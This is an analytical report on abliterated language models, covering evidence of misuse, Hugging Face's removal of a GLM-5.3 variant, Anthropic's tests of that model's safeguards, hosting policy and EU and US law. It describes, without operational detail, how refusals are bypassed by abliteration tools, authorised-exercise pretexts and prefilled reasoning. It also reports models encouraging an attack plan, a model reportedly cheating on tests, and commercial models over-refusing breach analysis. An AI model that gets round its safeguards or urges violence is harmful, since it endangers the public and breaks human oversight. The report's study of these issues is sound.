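Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer "in under three seconds", including where to look for one. Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf". In a later video quoted by WXXI News, he described them as being on "kind of the black market". His first description was more accurate, since anyone can download abliterated models for free from a public website.

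The session vividly showed that the models comply with harmful requests, but the published accounts contain no mention of anyone checking the answers or comparing them with web search results. A fluent answer about a nuclear bomb doesn't mean that the reader could build one. Concealing the models' names was a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't repeat the tests without them.

Within a week, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the committee had also met with OpenAI and Anthropic. Committee members mentioned the NCITE briefing to Axios, but the meetings with the companies were about advanced closed models, so the briefing may not have prompted them.

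The clearest consequence was a second demonstration on 1 September, this time for the whole of Congress. It had seven laptop stations where visitors could see how models might choose targets or write propaganda (NCITE, 2026). One congressional staffer obtained a plan for an attack, asked the model whether to carry it out, and got the reply "Yes, you should". Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not known about abliterated models before. NCITE's director said the visit was meant to inform lawmakers, but NCITE's account mentions no bill or rule that followed from either event.

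### Reported cases of use

The best-known case comes from a pro-ISIS chatroom in January 2026. According to the non-profit Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, a participant posted what appeared to be a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI about the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The participant also claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making any explosive. The project's researchers could not get step-by-step instructions from the free version, but that doesn't establish what the paid version would do. Uncensored AI is an online platform rather than a model on a private computer, and the project doesn't say which model it uses.

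In another case, which concerns abliteration more directly, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. WXXI News attributes this to research by Alice, which sells AI security and benefits from concern about such tools. The exchange suggests that at least one forum user knew of Heretic, but not that anyone used it for fraud.

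Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorist use of technology, has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article by Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say whether any of the tools was an abliterated model, or how much the AI contributed to each attack. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT, according to the Politico article.

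| Reported case | Grade | Link to an abliterated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-ISIS participant's conversation about explosives | Claim | None established |
| X users who said they made pornography with abliterated models | Claim, often of legal activity | Stated by the users |
| Forum advice to use Heretic for scam calls | Observation of advice | Direct, but no known use |
| Underground posts about uncensored models | Observation of advertising and instructions | Not reported separately |
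| Muah.AI's use of uncensored models | Observation of a working service | Fine-tuned models |
| Plots and attacks in the Tech Against Terrorism tracker | Documented incidents | Not reported |

### Compliance, accuracy and added capability

An abliterated variant's answer helps a criminal only if it is correct, usable and hard to get elsewhere. Suppose someone sends 100 harmful requests to both Heron, the imaginary model from earlier examples, and its abliterated variant.

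| | Heron | Heron-abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 20 | 90 |
| Correct and usable answers | 10 | 45 |
| Correct and usable answers that a web search wouldn't provide | 2 | 9 |

In this invented example, the variant answers 70 more requests than Heron but provides new and usable information on only seven more. The second number could be larger in practice, especially if developers train their models to refuse the most dangerous requests most firmly, but a test that measures only compliance can't determine it.

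There is strong evidence that altered models often answer requests that unmodified models refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that altered models complied far more often than unmodified ones, and in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of terrorism-related requests. However, some of DreamFast's Gemma variants still declined many requests.

The most striking result of Alice's test was that the abliterated models complied with nearly every request. Besides the five safety-trained models, Orr tested Dolphin 3.0, which its makers had already fine-tuned to refuse less. It still refused 42.7% of the requests before abliteration and almost none afterward. But the judge may have been too lenient. The test cut off every response at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, which leaves little room for a complete web page. The judge was supposed to accept a phishing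 response only if it contained a page ready for use, yet it accepted all 120 from the abliterated models.

There is much less evidence on whether the answers are correct. Alice's technical report acknowledges that the test didn't measure whether harmful answers were accurate or useful. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post for a general audience, nonetheless claims that any teenager can "immediately get detailed instructions" for making fentanyl or a pipe bomb. This claim goes well beyond the company's own evidence, because the test had no category for drugs and Alice did not verify any instructions.

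The harmfulness scores in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* have a related weakness, because false instructions can sound as harmful as true ones. Two judge models gave the uncensored models' responses an average score above 4 out of 5. Abliteration may also make answers less accurate. The most compliant variant in *Gemma 4 12B Unified* lost 8.1 points on a science test.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot comes closest to measuring what a model adds to a web search. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. For comparison, they had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. According to Hadley, nine gave technically accurate instructions.

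Only two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, so at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine were ordinary models. This supports the concern that AI can add to what a search engine provides, but it also means that an offender may not need an abliterated model. When researchers kept the technical content of a request the same but claimed a research purpose instead of a harmful one, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. An abliterated model mainly saves the user from inventing a pretext. Hadley's article does not separately measure how much the two stripped models added.

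He argues that looking for one decisive piece of information misses part of the danger, because encouragement and small corrections can accumulate over a long conversation. Samuel Hunter of NCITE similarly worries about isolated people whose chatbots praise their plans. The staffer's exchange in September illustrates the concern, but ordinary chatbots can also flatter and encourage users, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did in 2025. The published demonstrations don't show that abliterated models do this more than ordinary ones.

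Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, studied people using AI tools to respond to a social threat and found that a constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas. They conclude that safeguards can prevent people from planning attacks. The experiment was about ideas, so it gives only weak support for that conclusion. Because it compared two AI tools, it also can't show whether the unconstrained one is more dangerous than a search engine.

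According to Hadley, terrorism researcher Andrew Glazzard and his colleagues argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley mostly agrees, but thinks this preference makes abliterated models more worrying because they fit that description. He gives no figures on how many terrorists, if any, have adopted them.

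### Legitimate uses

Security testers need to imitate attackers. With a client's permission, they may write a phishing email or code that exploits a flaw, and an ordinary model may refuse to help. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists 413 models for offensive cybersecurity among those with "malicious functionalities", including some from WhiteRabbitNeo, which runs a commercial service. Testers and criminals can use the same model, so a model's description is weak evidence of who uses it.

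Researchers also need models that don't refuse. NCITE uses them to study how terrorists might plan attacks, and Hunter told NPR that police could use them to simulate attacks. Tech Against Terrorism included its two stripped models as a worst case to compare the others against. Safety researchers abliterate models to learn how refusals work and which kinds of training make them last.

Writers may need these models for scenes that a cautious model would soften or decline to write, such as those with a convincing murderer in a crime novel or cruelty in a war story. The study found 2,369 models advertised for adult storytelling. It also counted 390 models for medical advice and anatomy as potentially malicious, though patients and students have ordinary reasons to ask about both subjects.

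Excessive refusals can also obstruct official work. The Swiss court study used Heretic because models sometimes refused to work on criminal cases, which unavoidably describe violence. A less cautious model might solve the same problem without abliteration.

None of this shows how common each use is. Download counts don't show why people downloaded a model, and the GitHub applications that the researchers considered benign include only those whose developers published their code.

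### Why neither harm nor benefit is well measured

NCITE overstates the case when it calls the use of these models on private computers "untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement". Neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see the requests, but police who seize a computer may find the model's files and saved conversations, and a platform may have a record of the download. However, investigators usually need another reason to examine the computer first.

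Researchers can study websites, forum posts and download counts much more easily than private use, so the available evidence is skewed towards commercial services and people who talk about what they do. Novelists and careful criminals who work offline both leave little public evidence, so the absence of documented offences doesn't show that none have occurred.

Court cases may eventually provide better evidence, though Hadley warns that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Incident trackers could make those cases more useful by recording which model a suspect used, whether someone had altered it, and whether its answers contributed to the offence.

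## The October 2026 removal of a GLM-5.3 variant and the rules on hosting

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an abliterated variant of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The publisher had marketed the variant as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning for attacks on computer systems. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered other variants it called abliterated or unrestricted, including another based on GLM-5.3. Other publishers still advertised variants for offensive cyber work. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

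The only reported reason for the removal is second-hand. According to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, the publication Hive Security reported that the variant had violated the content policy. It found no evidence linking the decision to the chipmaker Nvidia, which had agreed to buy Hugging Face. A violation would not explain why Hugging Face left similar models up.

In mid-November, the removed variant was still unavailable and the sale to Nvidia had not closed. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, the US Department of Justice was investigating the sale's effect on competition, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promised to keep supporting open-source AI. Some bloggers still urged people to save copies of their favourite models, including the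 original GLM-5.3, and each saved copy makes a later removal less effective.

Hugging Face faced a similar decision in 2022 over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse. It first disabled the features that let visitors try the model on the site, then blocked access completely. It had no content policy covering such a case at the time.

### What the content policy covers

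Hugging Face published a revised policy in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) emphasized consent most, both to what users see and to how others depict them, and said the company would intervene in disputes between users and publishers "only when necessary". The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the document, had recorded no change by 21 October 2026, so the removal did not follow a new written rule.

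ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the two clauses most relevant to cyberattacks. They restrict:

- content "designed" to harm computer systems, interfere with them or get into them without permission
- content that tries to spread or produce malicious code, such as viruses

Neither cyber clause mentions refusals or safeguards. However, according to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content in response to "evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", so it could remove an abliterated model that breaches neither clause.

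Another rule might apply to abliterated models more widely. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. An edit that removes a model's refusals increases that risk. But ConductAtlas files the rule under a heading about Australian users, so it may apply only to them. No published account connects the rule with the October removal.

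Removal is only one of the measures Hugging Face can take after reviewing a report. According to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, it can also ask the publisher to change the content, or it can make the content less prominent, label it as not suitable for every audience, disable access to it or suspend the account. Hugging Face could have asked the publisher of the GLM-5.3 variant to rewrite the description, but whether it did is not public.

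### Three repositories with the same weights

Much depends on the description. Suppose three contributors publish identical copies of Heron-abliterated, the invented variant from earlier examples, with different names and model cards.

The first contributor keeps the name Heron-abliterated and writes only that the model refuses less than the original. The clause on unauthorized access covers content "designed" for that purpose, but this contributor designed the edit to reduce refusals in general. The clause on malicious code is harder to apply because the model can write malware on request, but so can many original models if a user gets around their refusals. If the clause covered every model with that ability, Hugging Face would have to remove many official releases too, while a narrower reading would let Heron-abliterated stay on the site.

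The second contributor calls the copy Heron-Breach and advertises it on the model card as a tool for breaking into other people's networks. That purpose is prohibited, so Hugging Face now has clear grounds to act. If the card mentioned only "offensive security", the purpose would be more ambiguous, because security professionals use that phrase for attacks they carry out with the target's permission. The name of the variant that Hugging Face removed is ambiguous in the same way.

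The third contributor gates the repository, names it Heron-Lab and describes it as a model for studying refusals and authorised security tests. The cyber clauses contain no exception for research or gated files, but the description still helps the contributor because it gives the model a legitimate purpose. It would help less if the contributor also showed off working ransomware on the model card. Heron-Lab would probably stay online, although anyone who passed the gate could do everything with it that they could do with Heron-Breach.

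The policy therefore mainly restricts what publishers say about their models. The owner of Heron-Breach could comply by rewriting the model card and changing the name, without reducing the risk from the weights. The rule still helps somewhat, because would-be criminals can more easily find a model that is advertised for crime. The rule also gives careful publishers a reason to say less about what a model can do.

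GitHub takes a similar approach but explains it more fully. To decide whether an AI project breaches its rules on terrorist content or non-consensual sexual images, GitHub considers how the maintainers configured and marketed the project, what the documentation contains, which outside sites it links to and what support the maintainers offer. These criteria would be better than a repository's description alone for telling whether it is for research or uses research as a cover.

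None of this explains why other variants marketed for attacks stayed online. One of their publishers claims to have tested a model by having it generate working ransomware. These variants likely stayed up because Hugging Face mostly acts on complaints and nobody had complained about them. Its handling of tools for making sexual deepfakes fits this pattern. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the company had removed some of these tools after earlier investigations by journalists, but that many remained. The remaining tools broke an explicit rule on consent, so ambiguous wording can't be the reason they stayed.

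The non-profit AI Forensics reached a similar conclusion about Spaces, the applications hosted on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in a test picture, and only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

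In August, before anyone had abliterated GLM-5.3, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The reporters Baptista and Chen describe those controls as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer enforce the screening and monitoring for people who ran the model themselves.

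Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published its own tests on 29 September, a few days before the removal. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined two separate questions, what the model could do and how easily people could get past its safeguards. The best-known figures from the tests, 12% and 100%, relate to different questions.

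The 12% measures GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, into complete working exploits. The tests run in an environment isolated from real systems. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56.

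The two models differ by 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 4.6 points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. The real margin is probably wider, because several attempts at the same vulnerability aren't independent.

A second benchmark contained 100 randomly selected tasks in which the model had to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 and Mythos on 6, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The earlier GLM-5.2 also succeeded on none.

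Anthropic's researchers then used the model on real software. In one experiment, they gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. A working exploit is better evidence of practical help than a compliance rate, but professional security researchers chose the task, so the result doesn't show what a novice could achieve.

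In simulated cases, the original GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request. It attempted the request 64% of the time when the researchers presented it as an authorised exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of the model's reasoning. A version that Anthropic had abliterated attempted the request 100% of the time. This figure measures willingness, so it doesn't mean that the abliterated model produced a working attack every time.

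Anthropic also tested the model on three collections of harmful requests, on which the original refused more than 90%. After abliteration, it still refused about 3% on one collection and 2% on another. Tom's Hardware reports that the abliterated GLM-5.3 still refused 6% of requests and the Flash version 14%, but doesn't specify which requests. The model's general scientific ability stayed broadly similar.

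Anthropic competes with the makers of open-weight models, and Tom's Hardware speculates that the post reflects the closed laboratories' wish to keep customers who are moving to cheaper alternatives. Independent assessments do support the post's account of GLM-5.3's ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. The security company Irregular later reported that GLM-5.3 had succeeded at multistage attacks in its tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Anthropic also reported that the same attacks failed against its safeguarded Claude models, but this comparison is uneven because nobody outside the company has Claude's weights to edit.

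### What a removal can achieve

Hugging Face has less to gain from deleting a variant because the original model's refusals are weak. In Anthropic's simulated cases, the original engaged 92% of the time when the more effective of the two tricks was used, compared with 100% for the abliterated model. An attacker who can't find an abliterated copy could often use the original, which Hugging Face has no reason to remove. The main advantage of the abliterated copy is that the attacker doesn't have to disguise each request.

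A second difficulty is that people can make the edit themselves. For small models, this takes so little time and skill that deleting one variant barely inconveniences anyone who knows about tools such as Heretic. Deletion still stops people who don't know about these tools or would give up after one failed search.

Abliterating a large model can be expensive. Anthropic needed 2,200 hours of processor time to abliterate GLM-5.3-Flash, at an estimated cost of $4,400. People who download a ready-made variant avoid that expense but still have to pay to run the model. Tom's Hardware estimates that the full GLM-5.3 needs eight high-end processors, which rent for about $30 an hour in total. On those figures, generating 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days and cost over $8,400. Tom's Hardware concludes that such models are less accessible to ordinary criminals than Anthropic implies. That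 is reasonable for individuals, but a criminal group that expected to make money from an attack could afford to run one.

Removal should therefore matter most for large, capable models, which are expensive to edit and require equipment that few people have. But this holds only if no equivalent variant remains available. Several developers had released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, so a user who lost access to one could switch to another. Hugging Face's removal of a single variant may have discouraged publishers from advertising models for attacks, but it probably had little effect on who could obtain an altered GLM-5.3.

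### The dispute over hosting

Weidmann, who developed Heretic, sees abliteration as neutral. He told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". In an NPR interview republished by WXXI News, he compared AI to a search engine and described criminal use as "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". On this view, a platform that deletes abliterated models punishes everyone for what a few users might do.

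Weidmann's argument about power is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but Anthropic chose who counted as trusted. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. The October removal also supports Weidmann's argument, because Hugging Face, a private company, decided which tools the public could have and did not explain the distinction it had drawn.

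The comparison with a search engine fits exploit development less well than some other uses, because a search engine finds pages that someone has already written, whereas GLM-5.3 worked for hours to build a new exploit. A publisher who advertises a variant for attacks also can't defend it as a neutral, general tool. Restricting access for a few months can have a purpose other than control, since it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them.

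Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is more concerned with scale. He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering altered models to everyone without restriction. He called such a collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested "conversations" with Hugging Face rather than a ban. His argument requires only that some people would misuse a model they can download in one click but wouldn't learn to make one.

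The number of such people is unknown because few cases of misuse have been publicly documented. The same convenience helps novelists, security testers and researchers, who would lose it too. Woodward's case is therefore stronger for variants that offer attackers something unusual than for the thousands of small general-purpose ones. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic", though his company sells protection against the attacks he has in mind.

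Arditi, whose 2024 research led to abliteration, said, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Hobbyists took the technique from his paper, in which he also warned developers that safety training is fragile.

The evidence can reasonably leave people torn between keeping and removing these models, but Hugging Face's content policy allows options in between. The platform could leave abliterated models online but make them less prominent, and remove only those advertised for crime. People looking for a particular model could still find it, while others would be less likely to come across it. This approach would depend on Hugging Face applying the same rule to every publisher, which it has not visibly done.

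### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself ran into excessive refusals in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent system broke into some of its internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Staff wanted an AI model to help analyse the logs, which contained the attacker's commands and code, but commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also avoided sending sensitive data to anyone else.

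Supporters of open models seized on the case. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the breach, calls it a clear example of how open models help cyber defence. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* acknowledges that openness "cuts both ways", because users can also remove safety constraints and use the models in ways their developers didn't intend.

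The breach supports the case for open weights more than the case for abliteration, because Hugging Face used the original GLM-5.2. That model had ordinary safety training, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". It was evidently permissive enough for this job. A defender with a stricter model, or with a task that looked more like an attack, might have needed an altered model. Closed developers could also have met the need by giving verified security teams access to less restricted models.

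### Hosted access through Abliteration.ai

Since September 2026, the company Abliteration.ai has sold access to abliterated models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The models run on the company's computers, and customers never receive the weights. Its co-founder, identified only as Devon, says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms value such models for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likened abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm.

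A service of this kind has powers that a publisher of files lacks:

| | Publisher of downloadable weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Check who the user is | Once, before download | Before and during use |
| Block a particular request | No | Yes |
| Keep records of use | No, only of downloads | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Only from new users | From everyone |

Abliteration.ai has used few of these powers. It offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions, but a customer who intends harm has no reason to turn it on. The company was working on measures to prevent violence and had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

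Hosted access also removes the main practical obstacle to using the largest models, because customers don't need to rent eight processors or know how to run them. This could make misuse easier for people with little money or skill, but the service could also leave more evidence for investigators than a model on a private computer. Whether it is safer than a downloadable file depends on how seriously the company checks its customers and their requests.

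### EU law on altered models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. The duties include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (danger on a very large scale). The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

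The Commission uses computing power as a practical indicator, treating a modification as significant if it took more than a third as much computation as training the original model. If the person making the change can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ for those classed as having systemic risk.

Abliteration normally falls far below these thresholds, because it does not involve ordinary retraining. Even Anthropic's unusually expensive edit of GLM-5.3-Flash would probably not have reached them. If each of the 2,200 processor hours ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the top speed of a modern data-centre chip, the total would be:

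2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², which is more than four times as much, and the higher threshold is more than 400 times as much. A hobbyist who edits a small model in minutes uses far less compute than either threshold.

The computing power used to abliterate a model is a poor measure of the effect. An edit that takes little computing power can remove nearly all of a model's refusals, while training the same model to write better Danish could take far more without making it any more dangerous. The Commission describes the threshold as indicative, so it could in principle treat a small edit as significant because of its effect on systemic risk. Until the Commission or a court does so, most people who abliterate models can expect to remain outside the provider rules.

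Hugging Face doesn't become a provider by storing someone else's model. Its duties as a host come mainly from the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, a host is generally not liable for users' illegal uploads unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. Nothing in the AI Act makes an abliterated model illegal in itself. A host that removes something must give the affected user its reasons, so Hugging Face may have explained the October removal to the publisher even though it did not answer a journalist. A publisher who disagrees can complain to the company or, in the EU, go to a certified dispute settlement body.

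### US law on altered models

No US federal law specifically bans publishing an abliterated language model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers or deliberately damage them with malicious code, but uploading a general-purpose model does neither. Someone who knowingly helps another person commit such a crime can also be guilty, though prosecutors would normally have to prove intent. A publisher's marketing could be evidence of that intent, so the difference between Heron-abliterated and Heron-Breach could matter in court as well as to Hugging Face.

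Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields hosts from civil lawsuits over what users upload and lets them remove material they consider objectionable. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges or copyright claims. Copyright takedowns follow a more formal procedure than removals under the content policy. A publisher who disputes a takedown notice can send a counter-notice, and under Hugging Face's terms the claimant then has 14 business days to start legal action.

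State law adds few requirements for most contributors. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and later modifications, so it might be unclear who counts as the developer of a sufficiently large model after someone edits it. The law's main requirements concern large companies' safety plans and incident reports, and it doesn't specifically require hobbyists to preserve a model's refusals.

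Lawmakers can ban a tool directly. By June 2026, the UK had passed legislation against distributing tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, though the law had not yet come into effect. Such a ban is easier to write for a tool with one harmful purpose than for a language model, which has both harmful and legitimate uses.

The US government has so far relied more on requests and pressure. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 at the government's request, and OpenAI delayed another. A request to withdraw a model works only if the model is closed. There were also reports in July that the administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach. The same month, 25 companies, including Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta, signed a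 letter asking the government not to place undue limits on open-weight models.
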